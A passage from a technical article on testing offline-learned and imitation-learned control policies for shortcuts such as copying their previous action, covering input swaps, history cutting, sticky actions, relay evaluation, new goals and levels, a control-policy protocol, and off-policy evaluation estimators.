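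Swapping can create combinations that could never occur, such as a last command of full speed in a drone that is hovering. The network has never trained on such inputs, so its output may not resemble anything it would do in flight. The engineer can reduce this problem by taking the replacement from a step in which the other inputs are similar. This is easy in the heating system, because every combination of sensor reading and previous action occurs in the log, but impossible when the other inputs determine the cue exactly. Gupta's test scenarios in Traffic-World avoid the problem because the conflict occurs in the environment itself.

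Swapping one input at a time can miss a shortcut when two inputs carry the same information. If a policy can read the last action from either the recorded command or the measured velocity, swapping only one of them may change its output little because the other still contains the old value. Such inputs need to be swapped together as well as separately.

### Adding noise or removing an input

A cruder method is to distort or blank out an input and measure how much the score drops. Li and colleagues did this with the version of VAD that takes the car's motion as an input.

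| Change to VAD's input | L2 error (m) | Collisions | Kerb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects or map any of the road, but its planned path was on average only 9 cm further from the driver's. But when Li and colleagues set the speed input to 100 m/s, the error in its planned path was 208 m.

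They conclude that VAD's plans depend mainly on the car's motion and that this makes it unsafe. The blank images are good evidence for the first claim, but they don't show that the cameras were useless, since blanking the images raised the collision rate by about 64% and the kerb collision rate by about 50%. Both rates started so low that these large relative increases look small next to the L2 error.

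The speed results are harder to interpret, because the test still compares the plan with the path the driver took at the true speed. If the car had been going half as fast, a good driver would have covered roughly half the distance, so the logged path would be the wrong comparison. The L2 error is almost the same when the speed is 50% too low as when it is 50% too high, and about twice as large when the speed is set to zero. A planner that simply multiplies speed by time would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible planner that relies on the speed reading. The altered speed also conflicts with the images, which show the car moving at its original speed, and VAD had no training examples that showed which of the two to use.

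Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, used the same test to evaluate AdaptiveAD, a planner designed to depend less on speed. It has two branches, one that plans from images without data on the car's motion and one that uses the motion data. A further module combines their plans according to the scene. The researchers trained their own copy of VAD for comparison. The columns marked "multiple" show each error as a multiple of the same planner's error with the true speed.

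| Speed input | VAD error (m) | Multiple | AdaptiveAD error (m) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Zero | 5.54 | 9.1 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Halved | 3.05 | 5.0 | 2.41 | 5.1 |
| Raised by half | 3.22 | 5.3 | 2.74 | 5.8 |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 | 24.5 | 5.06 | 10.8 |

Setting the speed to zero raised VAD's error by over 800%, which Tang and colleagues describe as a catastrophic collapse, and AdaptiveAD's by about 770%. AdaptiveAD's errors are smaller in metres, but they grew by a slightly larger percentage than VAD's when the speed was halved or raised by half. Tang and colleagues report that AdaptiveAD is markedly more resilient at every noise level, but its relative advantage is large only at 100 m/s, which is 360 km/h and won't occur in city traffic.

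The evidence is better on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark whose score doesn't depend on closeness to the driver's path. Zeroing the speed there cut VAD's success rate from 16.9% to 3.5% and AdaptiveAD's from 19.2% to 5.8%, so VAD kept about 20% of its successes and AdaptiveAD about 30%. AdaptiveAD's branches may also not be fully separate, because the image branch learns during training to reproduce some of the other branch's internal features. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that information about the car's motion could leak through these features, but they expect the effect to be negligible.

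A more informative test would keep the speed the same but change the scene so that the right action changes, for example by adding a stopped lorry ahead. A planner that relies on speed alone would still propose the same path.

### Cutting the history

A policy that copies its past behaviour needs a history to copy from, so another test is to shorten the history without changing the trained network. Yang and colleagues did this with all 50 of their kitchen policies, which normally received the last ten observations (camera images and the robot's own measurements, but no past actions). Training had included histories of every length from one to ten, so short histories were not a new kind of input.

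All 50 policies succeeded less often with only the latest observation than with ten, by between 3.5 and 22 percentage points. They all did worse with two observations as well, but most did about as well with five as with ten. The policies clearly used their recent history, but they could have used it to track moving objects, to copy their own motion, or both.

To find out whether the task required the history, Yang and colleagues trained new policies on shorter histories. They used one size of network (219 million parameters), 300 demonstrations per task and two training runs for each length:

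| Observations in training and testing | Error on held-out actions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 47.2% |
| 2 | 0.148 | 47.7% |
| 5 | 0.138 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 0.132 | 48.3% |

A policy trained on ten observations succeeded 27.9% of the time when restricted to one, while a policy trained on one observation succeeded 47.2% of the time. Most of the loss from cutting the history therefore came from how the first policy was trained, and the extra observations were hardly necessary for the task.

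A policy can rely on its history unnecessarily without performing worse, and the policy with ten observations did no worse than the one with a single observation. A shortcut is harmful when history helps a policy predict held-out actions but makes it succeed less often. The step from five observations to ten fits this pattern, since the error fell while the success rate dropped by 2.4 points, though two training runs per length are too few to be sure of such a small drop. Yang and colleagues suggest that a longer history helps a policy imitate the expert but makes it more sensitive to differences between the expert's runs and its own. The driving policies in *Grand Theft Auto V* showed the same pattern of better prediction and worse performance much more strongly.

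A large drop in performance can also be a sign that the policy uses its memory properly. In Blocks Ranking, another simulated task, a robot must sort three blocks through a fixed sequence of swaps and press a button after each one. The current view doesn't show which swap comes next. When Yang and colleagues cut the policy's history from 146 seconds to 8, its success rate fell from 95% to 28%. It still succeeded in all 24 episodes that needed only one swap, so the drop was confined to episodes where it had to keep track of several. Most failures came from putting a block in the wrong place, not from choosing the wrong swap, so the test doesn't show exactly what the policy used its memory for.

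### Scoring the steps where the action changes

The last test leaves the inputs unchanged and scores the policy separately on held-out steps where the logged action differs from the previous one and on those where it stays the same. A policy that repeats its last action will do very well on the steps where the action stays the same and very badly on the others.

Suppose the action changes in 20 of 1,000 logged steps. A policy that always repeats the last action is right 98% of the time. Another policy is right in 97% of the steps without a change and 80% of the steps with one, or 96.7% overall. The first policy has the higher overall score, although it misses every change. If the two groups of steps are weighted equally, the scores are 50% and 88.5%. In the heating system, equal weighting gives 50% for the policy that copies the last action and 90% for the one that uses the sensor, which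 are also their long-run accuracies in use.

Accuracy needs to be reported both for steps where the logged action changes and for steps where it repeats. With only two possible actions, a policy that always chose the opposite of the previous logged action would get every change right but every repeat wrong.

For continuous actions such as steering, the engineer has to decide what counts as a change. Li and colleagues used a related division, between driving straight on and turning. They compared two versions of a simple camera-based planner that received no direct motion data, one of which also learned to map the road:

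| | All samples | Straight on | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions without map training | 0.59% | 0.40% | 2.25% |
| Collisions with map training | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.78% |

Map training appears to make the planner worse on average, but it cut the collision rate in turns by about two thirds. Turns make up only 13% of the test samples, so they have little effect on the average. The comparison is rough because the rates for turns correspond to only about 14 collisions without map training and 5 with it. Tang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their copy of VAD, whose L2 error was 0.91 m in turns and 0.61 m overall.

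A low score on the steps where the action changes does not prove that a policy copies its last action, because these steps are hard for any policy. Two good drivers who see the same traffic light may brake half a second apart, and each would then be marked wrong on several frames if scored against the other's log. The scoring can allow for this by accepting a change that comes slightly early or late. A second policy, trained without the suspected cue and scored on the same steps, can also help. If both policies do badly, the steps are probably difficult or ambiguous, but if only the policy with the cue does badly, the cue is the likely reason.

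## Tests that take the policy away from the logged trajectories

Altering a policy's inputs shows what its network responds to, but not how the policy handles the results of its own actions. A closed-loop test does show this, but it must also take the policy off the logged paths, as the ice did in the maze. Researchers use the word "generalisation" for three different kinds of success in such tests.

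### Three kinds of generalisation

A policy may have to follow new trajectories in the same environment, act in new environments from the same family, or cope with dynamics or goals that never varied in the log. The heater has a version of each:

| What changes | Example | Copying the previous action | Following the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trajectory | The heater starts on the wrong setting | Right 20% of the time at the fifth step | 90% |
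| The environment, within its family | A building where demand switches once in 1,000 steps, starting on the right setting | At least 95% for the first 50 steps | 90% |
| The dynamics | Someone swaps the wires, so each setting has the opposite effect | 50% in the long run, as before | 10%, down from 90% |

A policy that relies on a habit of the logging policy will fail a test on new trajectories that separate the cue from the state. The environment is unchanged, so a policy that had learned how the environment works would pass. A policy without a shortcut can still fail if the log contained too few of the states that occur in the test.

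New environments give less clear results. In the building with steady demand, the copying rule outperforms the sensor-based rule over a short run. In a video game, a sound policy may fail on a new level because of an obstacle that wasn't in the log. But some shortcuts do need this kind of test. If a policy infers its task from the camera angle, the tester has to pair the angles with other tasks.

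A policy's failure after the dynamics or the goal has changed is weak evidence of shortcut learning, because even the best policy for the original system can fail. With the swapped wires, for example, the sensor rule loses 80 percentage points and the copying rule loses none.

### New starting points and forced detours

The simplest way to create a new trajectory is to change where the policy starts. In a simulator, the tester can set the state directly, for example by placing the agent near a door without its key. If the policy uses its history, the tester must also invent one, and its last action may determine whether a shortcut shows up.

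A forced detour avoids this problem. The policy starts normally, the tester overrides its actions for a few steps, and the policy then resumes control with a history that really happened. The ice in the maze had a similar effect, but it worked by changing the dynamics.

Both methods need a check that the policy could still succeed. For example, a player who starts late in a game of Pong can't reach the usual maximum of 21 points, however well they play.

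### Memorised action lists and sticky actions

New starting points may not be enough if the simulator is deterministic. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) describes how the standard software for training agents on Atari games originally started a game in the same state every time and always produced the same result from the same sequence of actions. A program could therefore find a good sequence by trial and error and replay it without using the screen images.

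A program called the Brute stores a tree of every history it has tried, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. Each branch always gives the same result, so one visit is enough to learn it. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

An offline learner can exploit the same loophole, because a log from a deterministic game contains complete winning sequences of actions. A policy that replays one would get a full score on an ordinary closed-loop test.

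Starting each game with a random number of idle steps prevents only the simplest kind of replay. Machado and colleagues note that the game is still deterministic afterwards, so methods like the Brute still do well, and that idle steps have no effect in Freeway. Replacing some actions with random ones disrupts a memorised sequence of actions, but it can also make a careful player fall off a ledge.

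They proposed *sticky actions* instead. At each step, the simulator repeats the previous action with probability $\varsigma$ and otherwise carries out the new one:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the policy chose and $A_t$ is the action the simulator carries out. With $\varsigma = 0.25$, a change of action is delayed by a third of a step on average. A player who watches the screen can adjust to this, but a fixed list of actions with 20 changes runs exactly as planned only 0.3% of the time ($0.75^{20}$).

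They trained the Brute and a deep Q-network for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score, while DQN lost at most 11%. Both programs were scored under the same conditions they trained in, so the table doesn't show what happens when a policy trained on a deterministic log is first tested with sticky actions. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, turns sticky actions on by default. It reports that they usually lower learning agents' scores somewhat but don't change which agent does better, so a small drop is not a sign of memorisation.

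Sticky actions don't detect the previous-action shortcut. A policy that repeats its last action chooses the same action the simulator would have repeated, so stickiness doesn't affect it. In the heating system, sticky actions with $\varsigma = 0.25$ would lower the sensor rule's accuracy from 90% to about 89% and leave the copying rule's accuracy unchanged. They also make the previous action useful to every policy, because it now affects what happens next.

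### Taking over from another agent

A tester can use another competent agent to reach unfamiliar but manageable states. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) calls this *relay evaluation*. One agent controls a simulated robot for a while, and then the agent under test takes over.

They define a state as *controllable* if it lies on a run with a high return and the run continues for long enough afterwards. To find such states, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four robots, for a total of 160 agents. From each agent's 200 runs, they kept the 100 with the highest returns and drew five states from each run. Every other agent for the same robot then started from these states and failed if the robot fell.

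The table shows failure rates for two of the algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and PPO, when the other agents used the same algorithm and differed only in random seed.

| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, other SAC agents' states | PPO, own states | PPO, other PPO agents' states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
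| Ant | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The low failure rates on agents' own states are a control because they show that a competent agent can continue from those states. The four-legged Ant rarely falls, whichever agent takes over. On the other robots, each agent had learned its own posture and often fell while trying to return to it after taking over from another agent.

Lan and colleagues conclude that the agents may have memorised actions for a limited set of states. The test doesn't show whether the agents relied on a false cue or lacked experience, because the states of different Humanoid agents hardly overlapped. When training included starting states from eight extra agents, the Humanoid failure rate on states from other SAC agents fell from 38.0% to 11.4%. With states from only one extra agent, it rose to 55.7%. Another method, which needs no extra agents, restarts an agent from its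 own earlier states and favours those with the lowest estimated value. It reduced the rate to 5.8%.

All these agents learned online. An engineer with logs from several controllers could test an offline policy in the same way by leaving one controller out of training and starting the policy from states in that controller's best runs. To test for the previous-action shortcut, the engineer should hand over control just before the right action changes. The last action in the history comes from a competent controller and usually suits the state, so a policy that copies it will look good until a different action is needed.

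### New levels and new instructions

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) reports the main test of offline learners in new environments. The test uses Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that generate any number of levels. Each game's levels differ in layout and dynamics but share the same goal. The test also uses WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million products, where the agent reads a request, such as one for a blue electric foot grinder under $50, and clicks through pages to find and buy the product. Each new request gives the agent a different goal in the same shop.

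| | Procgen | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 200 levels per game | 398 requests |
| Choosing settings | 50 levels | 54 requests |
| Testing | 100 levels | 500 requests |
| Main log | 1 million steps per game from a trained PPO agent | 452 human sessions, including those used to choose settings |
| Other logs | 10 million expert steps; 1 million mixed steps; 25 million steps from PPO's training | 100 to 10,000 sessions from an imitation policy |

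On Procgen, behaviour cloning scored higher on both training and test levels than three pessimistic or otherwise constrained value learners (conservative Q-learning, BCQ and IQL) and two sequence models (the decision transformer and a version of it without returns). The sequence models came close to behaviour cloning on the training levels but fell well behind on the test levels. All the offline methods did worse than PPO on both sets, although PPO had trained for 25 million steps and they had only 1 million.

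Behaviour cloning works well when the log contains only expert play, so Mediratta and colleagues also tested the methods on a mix of the expert's data and data from an earlier PPO agent that scored half as much. Behaviour cloning still did best on the test levels. The gap between training and test scores was similar for all the methods, so its advantage came mostly from learning the training levels better.

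They checked their implementations by training and testing on a single level. Most methods then did about as well as PPO in most games, and with mixed data the value learners matched or beat cloning in most games. The value learners' weakness therefore appeared when one network had to learn many levels.

Adding levels improved test scores more than adding data did. With the log fixed at 1 million steps, going from 200 levels to as many as 100,000 raised test scores for every method and hardly changed training scores. With 200 levels, going from 1 million to 10 million steps raised both scores slightly and left the gap between them almost as wide. The comparison is complicated because a new PPO agent was trained on each number of levels to collect the data. The agent behind the 100,000-level log had therefore also seen more levels, and may have had fewer habits tied to particular ones.

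A log drawn from many stages of PPO's training did not help behaviour cloning. Trained on samples of up to 10 million steps from this log, behaviour cloning scored below a policy trained without seeing the screen. Such a log should weaken policy confounding, but it also contains a lot of bad play.

The WebShop experiments compared only cloning, BCQ and conservative Q-learning. Cloning had the highest average score on both training and new requests. BCQ completed slightly more of the training requests perfectly, but cloning did so more often on new ones. With longer training, all three improved on the training requests and got worse on the new ones.

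These results don't show that any of the policies had learned a shortcut. A network could produce a gap between training and test levels by recognising a level from its background and replaying a route, but Mediratta and colleagues say methods on Procgen typically underfit, meaning they haven't fully learned even the training levels. Later studies may use only part of the benchmark. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), for example, selected games partly because earlier offline methods had done badly on them, so its averages aren't comparable with those for all 16 games.

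### Why value learners fell behind

Mediratta and colleagues believe that value learners do worse because they avoid actions that aren't in the log, which leads to poor choices in unfamiliar states. They think a cloned policy instead does what the expert did in the most similar training state. They didn't test this explanation.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that a merged log looks like a log from one "average" environment if it doesn't record which environment each run came from. In a simplified version of their example, two levels look identical. The left door gives a reward of 1 in the first level and −1 in the second, the right door does the reverse, and a middle door gives 0.5 in both. The experts nearly always took the door that gave 1, so both outer doors have an average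 logged reward of about 1. A value learner therefore picks one of the outer doors and gets 0 on average, although the middle door would have given it 0.5.

The level is again a hidden confounder, because the experts knew which level they were in and the log doesn't record it. But cloning would also earn about 0, because it would choose left and right about equally often. The example explains why value learners can fail, but not why cloning beats them. It also doesn't match Procgen well, because the PPO agent that produced the logs saw only the screen, as the learners do.

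Their proposed algorithms keep the runs from each environment separate, estimate a policy's value pessimistically in each, and choose the policy with the best average. For one of them, the expected shortfall in new environments is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal{N}}{n}} \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{i,\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_{i,h}(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of environments in the log, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different policies the learner can represent, and $\Gamma_{i,h}$ is the uncertainty about environment $i$ at step $h$ along the path of the best policy $\pi^*$. More data from the same environments reduces only the uncertainty term. Four times as many environments halves the other term, which fits the Procgen finding that more levels helped more than more steps.

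### Uneven pessimism

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that how well value learners generalise depends less on the amount of pessimism than on whether it is even across equivalent situations.

One test uses a simulated arm with two joints, whose base sits on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. The correct movement is the same from every base position, except that it rotates with the base. The policy trains with the base in four positions, 90° apart, and is then tested with the base anywhere on the circle.

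They first trained a network to reproduce action values that they had made too low on purpose. In the "even" version, the reduction was the same in all four positions. In the "uneven" version, it differed between them. The table shows the average return in testing, where about 1 is the best possible:

| Largest reduction in value | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
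| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

With a reduction of 10, the uneven version also failed in training, with a return of 0.51, so poor generalisation explains only part of that result. In the two rows above, both versions were perfect in training.

Two theorems support the experiment. The first shows that evenly applied pessimism of any size allows optimal behaviour in new positions, with high probability, if the best action keeps a large enough lead over the others. The second shows that in some problems, mild but uneven pessimism guarantees failure where much stronger, evenly applied pessimism succeeds. Both assume an infinitely wide network that learns from given values.

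An offline learner's pessimism depends on which actions the log contains, so uneven data can make that pessimism uneven. Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL on logs from a single position. With a mixed-quality log, it scored 0.34 in testing. Adding copies of the data rotated by multiples of 90° raised the score to 0.68, and an extra penalty for giving different outputs on rotated inputs raised it to 0.96.

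The study weakens the claim that caution itself explains the Procgen results, but it doesn't overturn the results. It did not rerun Procgen or compare the value learners with behaviour cloning, and no simple rotation turns one Procgen level into another. The theorems also require the best action to remain ranked highest in the training situations. In the idle operator's heating log, strong pessimism ranked the wrong action highest, and no amount of evenness would correct that.

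### New goals for the same driving history

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a closed-loop test for planners that extrapolate a car's past motion. It uses scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. The planner receives one second of history and must reach a goal.

Each of the 3,888 scenes in the ordinary test set, Test4k, uses the goal that the recorded driver reached. The second set, Causality9k, uses a program that searches the road map for other places the car could go by turning, changing lane or driving straight on. The program sets each new goal at the same distance as the recorded one and keeps the history unchanged, which raises the number of cases to 9,096. A planner that continues the logged motion should do much worse when the same history comes with a different goal.

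They tested MTR, a network trained by imitation to predict six possible paths, and MTR combined with reinforcement learning in the simulator. They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning alone.

| Planner | Test set | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, most probable path | Test4k | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| MTR, most probable path | Causality9k | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
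| MTR, path nearest the goal | Causality9k | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| MTR with reinforcement learning | Test4k | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| MTR with reinforcement learning | Causality9k | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Test4k | 4.4% | 33.9% | 56.0% | 5.7% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Causality9k | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |

MTR's most probable path doesn't take the goal into account, so its fall from 51.0% to 20.6% is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Zhou and colleagues call that comparison unfair, so they added a version that picks the path nearest the goal. They report no Test4k score for this version, so its drop is unknown.

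The new goals may also be harder to reach. Replaying the recorded drivers' actions on Test4k reaches the goal in 99.8% of scenes when the other traffic also follows the recording, and in 82.3% when it reacts. Nobody drove to the generated goals, so there is no replay figure to compare against. Results also depend heavily on the controller that turns a planned path into acceleration and steering. Without it, MTR reached only 9.3% of the goals on Test4k under the same vehicle model.

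The combined planner lost only 8.4 points on the new goals, which suggests that the extra training made it respond to the goal. But it collided or left the road in 49% of the Causality9k cases, compared with 24% for MTR with the nearest path. The policy trained by reinforcement learning alone had the smallest drop, 0.3 points, because it hardly ever reached a goal in either set.

### Measuring against chance

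A small drop in score between training levels and new levels can mean that a policy was already failing in training. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends reporting a random policy's score on the same levels next to the gap. In the game Heist, PPO agents trained for 8 million steps scored 2.88 on new levels, and random play scored 3.15.

Test scores also depend on how a policy turns its probabilities into actions. In the game Miner, the same PPO agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled their actions and 0.60 when they always took the most probable one. Random play scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action may repeat a failing path indefinitely, though the experiments don't establish this. The heater policy that copies its last action gets stuck in a similar way unless it samples. Nine of twelve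 published Procgen codebases sampled actions during testing without any explicit choice to do so.

### A protocol with a control

None of these tests alone separates reliance on a cue from a harder task. A second policy that lacks the cue can do so, if it faces the same situations:

1. Name the suspected cue, and prepare pairs of starting situations that are alike except that the cue agrees with the state in one and conflicts with it in the other.
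2. Train a control policy on the same log with the same network and settings, but replace the cue with noise.
3. Run both policies from every start with the same rule for choosing actions. Also run a random policy and, if possible, a competent controller.
4. Subtract the control policy's drop from the full policy's drop.

If $F$ is the full policy's success rate and $C$ the control's, the effect of the cue is

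$$(F_{\text{agree}} - F_{\text{conflict}}) - (C_{\text{agree}} - C_{\text{conflict}}).$$

For the heater, the accuracies at the fifth step are:

| Policy | Previous action agrees with demand | Previous action conflicts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the previous action | 79.5% | 20.5% | 59 points |
| Trained without it | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Random settings | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Original controller | 100% | 100% | 0 |

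The whole drop of 59 points is due to the cue. If both policies had lost 59 points, the drop would have been due to the conflicting starts being harder. If the original controller had failed too, those starts might have been impossible. A control policy that scores no better than chance in either condition can't be used to measure how much harder the conflicting starts are.

The length of the run matters because, after 50 steps, the copying rule is right about half the time from either start. By then the drop has disappeared, but the policy is still 40 points worse than the control. The tester should therefore record results soon after the start as well as over the whole run, and compare the policies' scores as well as their drops.

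The test needs many runs. With $n$ independent runs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the estimated effect can be as high as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 percentage points for 100 runs and 5 for 400. Both policies also need to be trained several times, because Codevilla's driving policies behaved differently when only the random seed changed.

Removing the cue doesn't always give a fair control. When the last command was removed from the drone policy's inputs, the policy copied the measured velocity instead, so the tester has to check that the remaining inputs don't reveal the cue. Some cues are also needed for the task. The maze agent needs its location, so its control should keep the location and train on data in which both signals occur on both routes. Collecting such data requires a simulator or new logging.

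## Estimating a policy's value from the log alone

A closed-loop comparison with a control policy can take hundreds of runs, and an engineer in a hospital or a bank may not have permission for even one. The engineer then has to use off-policy evaluation, which estimates from the log how much reward the new policy would get. The engineer can reweight the logged runs, learn a value function for the new policy, or build a simulator from the log and run the policy there.

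### Reweighting the logged runs

*Importance sampling* keeps the logged returns but gives more weight to the runs that the new policy would have produced more often. For $n$ logged runs of $H$ steps, with return $G_i$ in run $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid h_t)},$$

where the actions and histories are those of run $i$. The environment's own probabilities would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, and the method needs no model of the system. The estimate is right on average if the evaluator knows the logging policy's true action probabilities, and if that policy sometimes takes every action the new policy might take.

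This is difficult because a run's weight is the product of one factor per step. Suppose an operator chooses between the heater's two settings by tossing a coin, and the new policy always follows the sensor. Each step's factor is 2 if the operator's choice matched the sensor and 0 if it didn't, so a run has a nonzero weight only if every step matched.

| Steps in a run | Weight of a matching run | Matching runs expected among 100,000 |
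|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 98 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1 |

With 20 steps, the log will probably contain no matching run, in which case the estimate is zero. If it contains one, the estimate is about ten times that run's return.

The heater example avoids this problem because the heater's past actions affect neither the demand nor the sensor. The evaluator can therefore weight each step separately, and half the steps remain usable however long the run is. When earlier actions change later situations, as in medicine, the evaluator needs the product of all the ratios up to each reward.

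### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* estimates how many equally weighted runs would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Four runs have an effective sample size of four if their weights are equal, but only 1.6 if the weights are 10, 1, 1 and 1. If the new heater policy follows the sensor only 90% of the time, every run gets some weight, but 100,000 runs of ten steps still have an effective sample size of only about 710. With 20 steps, it falls to about five.

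A large effective sample size can be misleading, because the formula uses only the runs in the log. Suppose a new policy gives a drug to half the patients, while the doctors in the log gave it to one in 10,000. A log of 1,000 patients probably contains nobody who took the drug. Every weight is then about 0.5, and the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum possible, even though the log has no evidence about half of the policy's decisions. The average weight can be used to detect this problem, because it should be close to 1 but is about 0.5 here.

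Many evaluators divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This *self-normalised* version varies less from one log to another but has a small bias. In the drug example, its estimate for a policy that treats half the patients would be the average outcome of the untreated patients.

### Learning the new policy's values

*Fitted Q-evaluation* uses the same kind of regression as Q-learning, but the target contains the new policy's action instead of the best one:

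$$y=r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a').$$

The evaluator repeats the regression until the values settle, then averages them over the starting states. It doesn't multiply weights, so long runs cause less variance. It also doesn't take a maximum over actions, which would favour overestimated ones. But a policy trained on the same log may already choose such actions, and the evaluator must then estimate their values in states where the log doesn't contain them.

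Importance sampling and a learned model can correct each other. For a single decision with input $x$, the *doubly robust* estimate starts from the value $\hat V_{\text{model}}$ that a reward model $\hat r$ predicts for the new policy, and adds the model's weighted errors on the log:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V_{\text{model}}+\frac1n\sum_i w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the reward model or the logging probabilities are correct.

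In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) compared these estimators on records from tutoring software. The action was the difficulty of the next exercise, and the reward was higher for correct answers to harder exercises. On one dataset, they evaluated a new policy that would be best if their model of students' answers were true. Under that model, the new policy's value was 0.787 and the existing policy's was 0.651. Self-normalised weighting of the real answers gave 0.537 for the new policy and 0.641 for the existing one, so the new policy now appeared worse. The doubly robust estimate for the new policy was 0.623. The model of students' answers was much less accurate on this dataset than on the other three.

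Girard and colleagues treat agreement between estimators as a sign of reliability, but agreement can't reveal an error that all the estimators share, and theirs all used the same measure of each student's ability. That measure came from the student's complete record, including answers given after the exercise in question. The software won't have those later answers when it chooses an exercise for a new student, and Girard and colleagues acknowledge that its early choices will be less accurate as a result.

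### When every estimator is wrong in the same way

The original heating log omits the demand and records a reward of 1 at every step, so all these methods wrongly give a perfect score to both the copying rule and the sensor rule. Any weighted average of ones is 1, and both fitted Q-evaluation and a simulator fitted to the log assign a reward of 1 to every action. A coverage check doesn't reveal the problem, because both actions are common in the log whenever the two inputs differ.

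The idle operator's log gives the correct long-run values, 50% for the copying rule and 90% for the sensor rule, because that operator's choices did not depend on demand. A log can therefore be more useful for evaluation even when the controller that produced it performed worse.

| Method | The log lacks coverage | A confounder is hidden | The evaluator shares the policy's faulty inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
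| Importance sampling | A few runs dominate, or the runs it needs are missing | The weights omit the real reasons for the logged actions | Harmless if the log includes the true action probabilities, but harmful if the evaluator estimates them from those inputs |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Values of unfamiliar actions are extrapolations | Average logged rewards differ from the effects of the actions | States that the policy confuses get the same value |
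| Learned simulator | Responses to unfamiliar actions are guesses | Simulated responses repeat the logged correlation | The simulated world may reward the policy's shortcut |

### Simulators built from business event logs

A *business event log* records the name and time of every activity an organisation carried out in each case, such as a loan application. In *Learning optimal policies from event logs through reinforcement learning*, Branchi, Buliga and colleagues used two logs of loan applications, BPIC2012 and BPIC2017. Their policies chose the bank's next activity, such as making an offer or calling the customer, while the customer decided whether to accept. The reward was the bank's profit, which they set at 15% of an accepted loan minus €36 per hour of staff time.

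The policies were trained on the earliest 80% of each log, using conservative Q-learning and a simpler method that groups similar histories into states. They were then run in a simulator built from the remaining 20%. The simulator was therefore based on different customers but the same log, so it reflected the same bank's habits and the same choice of what to record.

One version of the simulator drew customers' responses from fixed probabilities. The other used decision trees based on the loan amount and earlier activities. The table shows the average profit per application. The "existing policy" is the bank's usual behaviour, which the simulator should reproduce.

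| Log | Simulated responses | Existing policy, last 20% of the log | Existing policy, simulated | Best learned policy, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPIC2012 | Fixed probabilities | 328 | 275 | 375 |
| BPIC2012 | Decision trees | 328 | 688 | 915 |
| BPIC2017 | Fixed probabilities | 1,299 | 1,598 | 1,731 |
| BPIC2017 | Decision trees | 1,299 | 1,136 | 1,496 |

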